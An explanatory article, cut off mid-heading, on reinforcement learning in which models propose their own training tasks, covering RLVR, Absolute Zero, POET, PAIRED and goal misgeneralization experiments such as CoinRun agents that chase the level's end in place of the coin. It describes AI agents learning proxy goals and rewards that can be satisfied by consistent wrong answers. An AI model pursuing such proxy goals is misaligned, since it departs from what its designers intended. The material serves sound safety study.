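# Self-proposed training tasks and open-ended curricula for language models

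## Who chooses the tasks in reinforcement learning, and what a designer controls

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts problems, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and an update makes attempts like those that scored well more likely. Ordinarily, people choose the problems, such as competition mathematics or programming exercises that come with tests.

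Some systems let the learner choose its own training tasks. The model plays two roles, a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, places this kind of self-play one step beyond systems in which a model generates only its own answers or rewards. The idea predates its use with language models. In 2019, a system named POET evolved obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that had to cross them. The most ambitious form is the open-ended curriculum, a stream of tasks that the builders hope will keep providing something new to learn. How much the human designer still controls the behaviour that training strengthens, and the goals that come with it, depends on details of the training.

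### One training step

Suppose the task is to count the prime numbers below 100. The model samples a batch of answers, perhaps 16, with enough randomness that they differ. A verifier, meaning whatever decides if an answer is right, then checks each one. Here it only needs to compare the answer with the known one, 25. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) also lists symbolic checkers for mathematics and suites of unit tests for code, and counts such rewards as reliable because the model in training cannot directly manipulate them. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. In the set-up of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same reward, so a correct 25 is rewarded equally whether it follows muddled reasoning or a proof.

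The update then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One common recipe, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), grades on a curve. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the score of answer $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive score likelier and answers with a negative score less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Now suppose all 16 are right. Every reward equals the mean, every difference is zero, and the task moves the model nowhere. The same happens if all 16 are wrong.

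If the model solves a task with probability $p$, all $n$ answers score alike with probability $p^n+(1-p)^n$. With 16 answers, this is about 3 in 100,000 at $p=0.5$, 44% at $p=0.95$, and 85% at $p=0.01$. The model therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of problems as it gets better at them, and it also learns almost nothing from problems far beyond its ability.

### Tasks and reward are separate choices

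Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Its objective fits on one line:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ for the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to task $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward that answer $y$ earns. $D$ is the task distribution: how often each possible task turns up in training. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes $J$ large. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) reads the formula as one average inside another, first over problems and then, for each problem, over the model's answers. (Many papers carry a reference answer along with each task in $D$; the version above folds it into $r$.)

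The formula lets a designer change the task distribution $D$ and the reward $r$ independently. If $r$ still gives 1 for a correct final number but $D$ changes from 90% arithmetic and 10% geometry to the reverse, training will favour different parameters. If the problems stay the same but a majority vote among the model's own answers replaces the answer key, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a problem earns full marks for it.

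*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that change only the tasks and others, such as majority voting, that change only the reward. Of the task methods, DAPO discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, because they yield a zero update. GRESO tries to predict such groups and skip them before using any computation on them.

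In ordinary RLVR, people fill in both parts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Absolute Zero* that RLVR no longer needs human-written reasoning, but human experts still supply the questions and reference answers, and so fix $D$.

### Why researchers want the learner to choose

The first reason is that human-written problems may run short. Experts need time to write good problems with dependable answers, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that people can keep producing them at the scale and quality that stronger models will need. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) raise the broader concern that developers are exhausting most of the high-quality human sources. The paper presents self-play as a way to turn a finite stock of human knowledge into much more practice material.

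One-shot RLVR, also reported in the survey by Yu and colleagues, complicates this argument. It cut the training set to a single example and matched the performance of training on 7,500, so a shortage of problems was probably not what limited that model. The training more likely drew out abilities the model already had, and the result is weak evidence that one problem is enough to teach a model something new. Still, it is a reason to be careful with reports that self-written tasks did as well as human-written ones, because the human-written tasks may have contributed little.

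The second reason is that models may surpass the people who write their tasks. Zhao and colleagues raise the hypothetical that a superintelligent system might learn little from tasks written by humans. A milder version of this problem follows from the arithmetic above and doesn't require superintelligence. Once a model solves nearly everything in a collection, the collection stops producing updates, and a person or a model has to write harder problems. A proposer that improves along with the solver could in principle do so indefinitely. It could also drift back towards what the solver has already mastered, which Yu and colleagues describe happening as training goes on in their paper on self-play.

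### Six things the designer still sets

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, built by Zhao and colleagues, is a language model that writes and solves its own coding tasks, so its training objective uses tasks sampled from the model instead of from a human dataset. Its designers still had to make six decisions, as does anyone who builds a system of this kind.

1. The space of tasks that the proposer can express. The Absolute Zero Reasoner works with a Python program, an input and an output, and each task hides one of these and asks for it. It has no way to pose a question about history, or about how to treat a customer.
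2. The task filter, the rule that decides which proposed tasks may enter training. Here a program must run without error, avoid a list of banned software packages, and give the same output on two separate runs.
3. The proposer reward, the score that trains the proposer. Zhao and colleagues pay nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves, and otherwise pay one minus the solver's success rate. A task solved once in eight tries earns 0.875, and one solved seven times in eight earns 0.125. This is a learnability reward: it pays for tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails.
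4. The verifier, or more generally the solver reward. In this case Python runs the code and the solver earns 1 for a match. Other designers use a self-consistency reward, which pays an answer for agreeing with the model's other answers and never checks it against anything outside.
5. The starting model and its prompts. Zhao and colleagues began from existing models, mostly of the Qwen2.5 family, and their prompt tells the proposer to write something different from the examples it sees.
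6. The decision to stop, or to pick one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) over another.

If a designer neglects any of these, a default takes effect. Without a filter, for example, the software admits every task it can read.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) defines the task filter as a function $F$ that maps each proposed task to 1 (admit) or 0 (reject), and separately defines the solver reward, which drives the updates on admitted tasks. On coding tasks, the paper compares runs that use the same rewards with the filter on and off. The filtered runs learned and the unfiltered ones collapsed. The filter therefore gives a designer a way to control training that is separate from the reward, at least in a setting where some programs have no single correct output.

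The starting model shapes $D$ from the first step. In their self-play paper, Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each without examples, and compared the results by Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The models' queries clustered in markedly different regions. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 lower. Prompting mattered even more. Prompts that drew on a set of 175 seed instructions, which itself scored 20.0, raised the score to 29.1. The experiment measured what models propose before any self-play training, so it does not show how far these initial differences survive thousands of updates.

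A stranger result also suggests that the starting model matters. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites work by Shao and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made specific models better at mathematics even when the rewards were spurious. The proposed explanation is that training activated reasoning patterns the models had learned in pretraining. If so, some of the improvement that seems to come from a clever reward is due to the starting model.

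Somebody also has to decide when to stop training, because further rounds may not help. Yu and colleagues trained models on their own guessed labels. By the third round, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 on mathematics benchmarks, and one with 7 billion had risen from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought marginal gains or losses. These models did not write their own problems, so systems that do may not peak at the third round. In both cases, a designer who keeps the best checkpoint needs a way to compare checkpoints, and this is nearly always a benchmark that people wrote. The benchmark then affects which model is kept, even though it is not part of the training objective.

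### What "reinforcing a goal" can mean

What the trained system ends up pursuing is a separate question from what the designer sets up. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) adapts earlier categories from AI safety research to distinguish three levels that are useful here.

The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including what goes without saying, such as that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentive is the pressure the algorithm actually applies. The agent incentive is what the resulting agent in effect optimizes. Their example is biological evolution, imagined as if somebody had run it with the ideal objective of producing beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which does not include intelligence. The agent incentives are human desires such as hunger, which once tracked survival well but now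 contribute to obesity, which kills more people in rich countries than starvation does.

If the explicit incentive fails to capture the ideal objective, the designer has a specification problem. Even when the explicit incentive is sound, the agent incentive can depart from it, and the agent then pursues something else. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive is close to a direct translation of what the designer wants, such as accuracy for someone who wants an accurate classifier. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that in open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something good. They argue that this indirectness makes these systems harder to control.

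A learnability reward is a guess of this kind. Designers reward medium-hard Python puzzles only because they hope that a model that keeps working on them will become a better reasoner.

To know which goals a training process reinforces, we need to know both what the algorithm rewards (the explicit incentive) and what the trained model pursues (the agent incentive). The first can be read from the code, but the second requires watching the model in situations that differ from training. The six settings affect the explicit incentive and the conditions under which it operates. Only the starting model affects the agent incentive more directly, through any dispositions left from its earlier training.

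### Right reward, wrong goal

Researchers call the second gap goal misgeneralization. The system learns a goal that earned reward in training but differs from the intended one in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between getting the coin and running right. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

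Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. The agent must earn low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there must be more probable under a model of goal-directed agents than under a model of devices with no goal. This excludes agents that merely break down. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widen the definition to any learning system and add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They define a goal as a task that the behaviour can be seen as performing well, and say that this requires no inner representation or desire. That is a sensible standard for language models, because claims about their inner wants are hard to check.

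These experiments matter for self-proposed tasks because changing $D$ changed the goal the agent learned, even though $r$ stayed fixed. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the learned goal. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a small grid world where an agent collects apples (+1 each), avoids monsters (−1 per collision), and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200-step test length.

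A program generated the CoinRun levels with different layouts and obstacles, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so this variety was not enough to teach the agent to pursue the coin rather than the end. In a maze version, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, it kept heading for the upper right corner until the region where the cheese could appear had grown quite large. A proposer rewarded for difficulty may or may not produce tasks that distinguish the intended goal from one that usually coincides with it, because its reward does not depend on whether the tasks do so.

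In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means roughly skill at finding means to ends, and he allows for a few exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. If he is right, greater capability alone does not ensure that a model has better goals.

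But the thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy in practice to give a system a chosen goal. Armstrong makes the same distinction in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal, no pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow it, which is a very strong claim. For a particular team with particular methods, though, he thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to work carefully on the goals, because the team may fail to instil the goals it wants, or may instil exactly the ones it wrote down and later find that they were wrong. Even if a suitable pattern of training exists, builders still have to find it. In RLVR the pattern consists of $D$ and $r$ together, and a designer who lets the learner write $D$ has to find it through the six settings.

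## POET: environments that evolve together with the agents that solve them

Systems that generate their own problems existed before POET. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, described a search for pairs of a new task and a modified solver. The search accepts a pair only if the old solver fails the task, the new solver succeeds, and the new solver can still do everything learned before. It takes the first pair that passes, which favours tasks that are quick to find and check. Users can also insert tasks, and Schmidhuber thought that doing this regularly should steer the system in a useful direction. His earlier system, from 1997 to 2002, had two modules that suggested experiments and bet reward on the results.

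In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues gave one agent two roles, a proposer called Alice and a solver called Bob. Alice acts for $t_A$ time steps, and Bob must then undo or repeat the result, which takes him $t_B$ steps. Bob loses reward for every step. Alice's reward is proportional to $\max(0,\,t_B-t_A)$, so she earns the most from tasks that are quick to set and slow to solve. The designers wrote both rewards, and the method works only in environments that Bob can reverse or the software can reset. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) adds that a hand-crafted penalty can steer Alice away from goals the designer does not want.

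### The walker and its courses

Alice and Bob work on one task at a time, whereas *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) keeps a population of obstacle courses, up to 20 in the main runs, and gives each course its own agent. Each agent is a small neural network, with about 2,700 connection weights, that controls a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. The network receives ten rangefinder readings of the ground ahead and 14 readings of the walker's own position and movement, and it sends commands to four motors at the hips and knees.

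At every time step, the walker receives the reward

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-100 & \text{if it falls}\\[2pt] 130\,\Delta x-5\,\Delta\text{hull angle}-0.00035\,\text{torque} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance it moved forward, the second term penalises tilting the body, and the third penalises effort. An attempt ends after 2,000 steps, at a fall, or at the far end of the course. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a total of at least 230, which by their observation means that it walks reasonably efficiently.

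A short list of numbers describes each course: the ranges of stump height, gap width, and step height, the number of steps in a staircase, and the roughness of the ground. When a mutation first introduces stumps, their heights range from 0 to 0.4. Later mutations move the ends of that range up or down by 0.2, to a maximum of 5. Gap widths start between 0 and 0.8, change by 0.4, and reach at most 10. A stored random seed lets the software reproduce the exact layout.

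### One course from mutation to admission

A run begins with flat ground and an agent with random weights. The program then repeatedly creates new courses from old ones, trains each agent on its own course, and tests agents on each other's courses. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the flat course produced a child course with small stumps at iteration 400. A child course must go through the following steps to join the population.

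1. The parent must be eligible. The agent on the flat course needed a score of at least 200, which generally means it could reach the end, even if not well enough to count as a success.
2. The program picks eligible parents at random, copies them, changes some or all of their numbers and draws a new seed, until it has 512 children. Each child course starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
3. That copy attempts the new course. If it scores below 50, the program discards the course as too hard, and if it scores above 300, as too easy. Wang and colleagues call this the minimal criterion.
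4. The program ranks the surviving children by novelty, which is the average distance between a child's list of numbers and the five most similar lists among all the courses admitted so far.
5. Every other agent in the population gets a try at the child course, once as it is and once after a single step of training there. The best performer becomes the course's agent. The program then applies the minimal criterion again, because the course may turn out to be too easy for one of the newcomers.
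6. Children enter the population in order of rank until they reach a cap. If there are now too many courses, the oldest ones leave, together with their agents.

The minimal criterion descends directly from a 2017 algorithm by Brant and Stanley that evolved mazes alongside maze solvers and kept a maze only if some current solver could get through it. POET also admits courses that no agent can finish yet, provided an agent gets far enough to suggest that training will help. Designers of language-model training avoid tasks the solver always or never solves for the same reason, although POET uses a filter and does not reward a proposer. A score below 50 also does not show whether a course is impossible or only too hard for the current walkers. This limitation is part of the appeal of later methods that select levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the learner's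 score.

The ranking in step 4 depends on the units the designers picked. By the formula as printed, a child that adds only a first set of stumps to flat ground lies 0.4 away from it, and one that adds only a first set of gaps lies 0.8 away. Gaps count as twice as novel only because the designers made their starting range twice as wide. The paper is also inconsistent about the ranking. Its main text gives priority to the children with the lowest scores, which would favour the hardest courses. The pseudocode in the supplement gives priority to the most novel children, as does the description of POET that the same group published a year later.

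Once a course is in, its agent trains on it with a method called evolution strategies. The computer makes 512 slightly altered copies of the agent, runs each on the course, and shifts the agent's weights towards the alterations that scored well:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon_i$ for the $i$-th random alteration, $\sigma$ for its size, $E$ for the score on the course, $n$ for the number of copies and $\alpha$ for the learning rate.

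The program also repeats the trial in step 5 at regular intervals for courses already in the population. If another agent does better on a course than the current one, a copy of the better agent replaces it. The stump course's parent, a flat course, gained a better agent this way. The original agent on the flat course had learned to shuffle forward on its knees, which works well enough without obstacles. Its copy on the stump course kept stumbling, and after several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright agent transferred back to the flat course. Given 3,000 iterations, the kneeling gait reached a score of 309 and the upright one 349. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off and trained the kneeling agent on flat ground for the same 3,000 iterations, its gait barely changed.

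### What the experiments compared

To test whether the courses POET solved were hard, Wang and colleagues took five of them and trained new agents on each directly, from random weights, with the same evolution strategies. They made five attempts on each course, of up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on a steep staircase, and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps. POET's agents had scored at least 230 on all five. The directly trained agents typically walked up to the first serious obstacle and stopped. On the gap course, one put a foot into the gap and balanced there until time ran out. An agent loses 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still, so stopping was a reasonable response to the reward.

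Those agents may only have needed easier courses to practise on first, so the second comparison used a curriculum that led straight to the target. It began on flat ground and made the course a little harder each time the agent scored 200. Each course setting either stayed the same or rose by one mutation step until it matched the target. Each attempt had the same number of training steps as POET had used on the target and its line of ancestors. Wang and colleagues graded target courses by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0, and roughness of at least 4.5. These are 1.2, 2.0 and 4.5 times the values in the standard "hardcore" version of the walking task. They sampled two targets at each of the three grades from each of three POET runs, and gave the curriculum five attempts at each target, or 90 in all. The curriculum often solved targets that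 met one threshold but fell well short on those that met two or three.

These results show that POET reaches some courses that this kind of direct curriculum does not. They don't show that POET beats hand-built curricula in general. All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, so it could not do worse than the control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some after-the-fact analysis is unavoidable when a system has no target of its own, and that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular course chosen beforehand. The control was also fairly crude, because it could only make courses harder and never went back to an earlier one.

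In each of the three runs, POET tested outside agents on courses about 19,000 times, and the outside agent replaced the current one in 49% to 54% of the tests. Many of these replacements were probably due to luck, because an agent's score varies by chance from one attempt to the next. The later version of POET required an outside agent to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The replacement rate fell from about 50% to 22%, and the system reached the same range of difficulty with about 80% of the computation.

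The better evidence comes from three more runs with all transfers disabled. Agents in these runs solved no courses that met all three thresholds, and the runs covered significantly less of the space of possible courses. So transfers matter here, even if most individual ones don't.

### What Enhanced POET changed

POET's list of numbers limits the courses it can produce. Gaps cannot grow wider than 10 and stumps have only one shape, so the program will eventually have tried everything worth trying. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, which can in principle produce any landscape. Mutations can change the network's weights and add nodes and connections. Early courses are therefore mostly flat or gently sloping, and later ones can have cliffs, spikes and jagged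 slopes that no one specified in advance.

But there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two such networks, so the old measure of novelty no longer works. The new measure compares courses by how the agents rank on them. Every agent, past and present, attempts each course. The program clips very low and very high scores, because outright failure and easy success both provide little information. It then ranks the agents by score and converts the ranks to evenly spaced numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of numbers.

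Suppose there are five agents, one of which walks with a leg raised. On flat ground this wastes energy and the agent comes last. On a course full of high stumps it comes first, and the other four each drop one place. The leg-raising agent's number changes by 1 and the others' by 0.25 each, so the distance between the two courses is $\sqrt{1+4\times0.25^2}\approx1.12$. Two courses that put the agents in the same order are at distance zero, however different they look. The measure doesn't use any information about stumps or gaps, so it could in principle work in any domain where agents get scores. But on the original courses, it took about 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to reach the same diversity and difficulty.

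The third change was a way to tell whether a run is still making progress. Wang and colleagues count the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every agent produced so far in the run, including the retired ones, and that some agent eventually solved. Trivial variations and impossible courses therefore don't count. Over five runs of each version, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations for the original POET but was still climbing at 60,000 for Enhanced POET, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited encoding. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the novelty measure and the transfer rule also changed.

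They also repeated the comparison with direct training on 15 target courses from early, middle and late in the runs. They added a second learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, and a new curriculum that started from flat ground and gradually reshaped it into the target. The alternatives could solve early courses, but direct training solved none of the late ones with either algorithm, and the curriculum did significantly worse on them than POET. The targets were again courses that POET had solved, and within each stage the group deliberately picked the course with the lowest first score.

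### What the designers fixed

Wang and colleagues describe Enhanced POET as a step towards AI-generating algorithms, which would one day build powerful AI from simple beginnings. Its designers still made all six decisions that the designer of a language model's self-play has to make.

| Setting | POET (2019) | Enhanced POET (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Space of tasks | Stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, each with a maximum | In principle any profile of the ground |
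| Task filter | Parent's score, minimal criterion, novelty of the terrain numbers | Parent's score, minimal criterion, novelty of the agents' ranking |
| Proposer reward | None: mutations are random | None: mutations are random |
| Verifier | The simulator and the walking reward | The same walking reward |
| Starting point | Flat ground, random weights, one fixed body | The same |
| Stopping | Up to 25,200 iterations | Usually 60,000 iterations |

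The verifier row matters most for the question of goals. Nobody chose the individual courses, but a person wrote the walking reward, which was the same on all of them. Mutations could make the ground rougher or the gaps wider, but they could not change what was rewarded. Even on courses unlike anything the designers had imagined, each agent earned its reward by moving forward without falling, tilting or wasting effort.

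In the terms of Ecoffet and colleagues, two of whom also worked on POET, the explicit incentive for the agents was close to a direct translation of what the designers wanted. The pressure on the courses was much more of a guess. Wang and colleagues favoured courses that were moderately hard and unlike earlier ones because they hoped this would lead to better walking by routes nobody could plan. The guess worked in this domain. The new measure of novelty gives the walking reward a second way to affect which courses are admitted, because the measure depends on how the agents rank, and their ranking comes from their scores.

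However, the fixed reward did not fully determine how the walkers behaved. On the wide-gap course, the same reward formula produced walkers that stopped at the edge and walkers that leapt across, depending on which courses they had trained on before. The kneeling and upright gaits on flat ground arose in the same way. The designers kept control of the reward $r$ but gave up much of their control over the task distribution $D$, and with it much of their control over *how* the agents would succeed.

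Enhanced POET did not produce general walkers. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on each other's courses, none could solve all or most of them. Agents from late, difficult courses often failed even on earlier ones. This isn't surprising, since each agent was rewarded only for how well it did on its own course.

In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) found a similar pattern when they let the walker's leg sizes evolve as well. They compared POET with a hand-made curriculum that rotated one population through five courses (flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs) and made a course harder when an individual scored 150 on it. POET produced a wider variety of bodies and did better on courses close to those it had trained on, but the hand-made curriculum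 did best on the hardest unfamiliar courses. Stensby and colleagues think the rotation forced its walkers to be careful, because failing on one of the five courses was often enough to eliminate an individual. Their POET runs were short and had not reached very difficult terrain, so longer runs might have changed the ranking.

A fixed reward does not guarantee that a self-proposing system will keep pursuing one kind of success. POET's walking reward means the same thing on every course because a course is only a shape. A task for a language model contains its own instructions, so a rule that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer can stay the same while the tasks change what a correct answer consists of, from sorting a list to finding a flaw in someone's security software. POET's designers had more control over what counted as success than a fixed reward would give the designer of a language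 model, largely because their domain was so simple.

These experiments also don't show what the agents had learned to pursue. Every course runs from left to right, so a walker that aims to reach the finish and a walker that just heads right behave identically. None of the tests moved the finish, whereas the CoinRun experimenters moved the coin. Because the agents are rewarded for moving forward, there is also hardly any difference between the intended goal and heading right for a test to detect.

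In the 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that for a process to be truly open-ended, its environments must change, including ultimately the reward function. They did not regard the fixed reward as a safeguard, and they suggest encoding a reward with each course so that it can evolve too. A version of POET with evolving rewards could invent courses that reward the walker for falling over. The minimal criterion would admit such a course if the walker's score on it were neither too low nor too high.

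## PAIRED: how the choice of levels affects which goal is learned

POET creates its courses by random mutation. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network to propose the environments. They named their system PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design.

The general problem is called unsupervised environment design. A developer programs an environment but leaves some features open, such as where a maze's walls go. An algorithm then fills in these features to produce a level, a complete environment that an agent can play. The algorithm should pick the levels that help the agent learn the most.

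The simplest method, domain randomization, fills in the open features at random. Random mazes rarely have long winding corridors, and the levels don't get harder as the agent improves. Minimax training instead uses an adversary, a network that builds levels and earns reward when the agent scores badly. The surest way to earn that reward is to wall off the goal, but the agent can't learn anything from an unsolvable maze.

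### How PAIRED estimates regret

PAIRED adds a third network. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train, and the adversary is the proposer. The antagonist is a second agent that plays the same levels, and its scores show roughly what is achievable. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
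3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The difference is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

$$\text{Regret}\approx\max_{\tau^A}U(\tau^A)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward from one attempt, $\tau^A$ is an attempt by the antagonist, and $\tau^P$ is an attempt by the protagonist. True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Nobody knows the best policy for a new maze, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's policy instead. Dennis and colleagues also tried a variant in which the two agents trained on the ordinary maze reward and only the adversary trained on regret. These agents learned to solve more complex mazes.

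The adversary gets no reward if it walls off the goal, because both agents then score 0, or if both agents always solve the maze equally fast. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't.

Among those mazes, the adversary gets a higher reward for the easier ones. An agent that reaches the goal at step $M$, with a limit of $T$ steps, scores $1-0.9\,M/T$. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that takes 25 steps scores 0.91, and one that takes 200 steps scores 0.28. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the adversary's reward is more than three times as high for the first. The level with the highest reward is therefore the easiest one the protagonist still fails, and it gets harder as the protagonist improves.

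The theory behind PAIRED is about the minimax regret policy, the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels. One policy scores 75 on every level, which counts as success. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. Training for the highest average score would select one of these five, since they average 80, even though each fails on one level. Minimizing worst-case regret would select the first policy, because its worst-case regret is 25 and theirs is 100. More generally, if the scores for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then a minimax regret policy will also succeed on all of those levels.

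PAIRED finds such a policy if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist. According to the paper, training may never reach that equilibrium in practice.

### The maze experiments

The adversary built each maze on a 13-by-13 grid, placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 pieces of wall. The agents saw only a five-by-five patch at a time. Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained protagonists on human-designed mazes that had not appeared in training. Each method had five training runs, with ten attempts per run on each test maze.

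| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax training | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's 18% is nine successes in 50 attempts by only five independently trained agents, so the exact figures are uncertain. The ordering agrees with what happened during training, when only PAIRED's adversary kept building mazes with longer and longer solutions.

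A second experiment used a simulated hopping robot and an adversary that applied forces to its joints. The experimenters raised the adversary's permitted strength over the first 300 iterations. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

The paper also claims an advantage over POET, but it compared PAIRED with a poor substitute. Much of POET's code is specific to its walker, so Dennis and colleagues used populations of minimax adversaries and agents instead. These populations lacked POET's filter against courses that are too hard, and they did about as well as domain randomization.

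The adversary's success also depended on the format it was given for building mazes. In another version, it went through the grid square by square, placing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The resulting agents solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the version in the main experiments. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary builds mostly impossible mazes in this format. Impossible mazes all give zero regret, which removes the incentive to build them but can also keep an untrained adversary from learning which mazes would earn more.

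The researchers also influenced the transfer results by choosing training settings partly based on how well agents did on a separate set of hand-made mazes, which included a different labyrinth.

### One reward, two goals

These experiments measure whether an agent can reach the goal. The choice of levels may also affect what the agent tries to reach, as the following simplified, hypothetical example illustrates.

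A mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 otherwise. Every maze is solvable, and the cheese is in the top-left corner except in a fraction $p$ of the mazes. A policy that seeks the cheese scores 1 on average, while one that seeks the corner and stays there scores $1-p$, or 0.999 when $p=0.001$. At that value of $p$, a batch of 16 mazes has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one where the two policies earn different rewards.

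Now suppose that the mouse goes for the cheese with probability $q$ whenever the cheese and the corner are apart. Its average score is

$$J(q)=1-p(1-q),\qquad \frac{dJ}{dq}=p$$

so the incentive to go for the cheese is proportional to $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 makes it 500 times stronger, and the reward is still 1 for cheese and 0 for everything else.

In the next setup, a proposer chooses the mazes. The best achievable score is always 1, so a corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on mazes with the cheese in the corner and 1 on all others. Its average regret is $p$, and a proposer rewarded with this regret will therefore raise $p$. Nobody has to specify that the mouse has confused cheese with corners, or even that this confusion is possible.

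A different proposer reward could have the opposite effect. If the proposer's reward were the mouse's own score, the proposer would lower $p$ to zero, and the mouse would never lose any score by seeking the corner.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, treats regret and learnability as serving the same purpose, since both favour tasks near the limit of the learner's ability. This seems right for difficulty, but the corner-seeking mouse is able to reach the cheese and fails because it heads for the corner instead. Zhao and colleagues' learnability reward, one minus the success rate, equals regret on any solvable task that the solver sometimes solves, but it is zero for a task the solver never solves. If the mouse always ignored the cheese, a proposer trained on this reward would therefore not be rewarded for moving the cheese away from the corner.

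### Theorems about proxy goals

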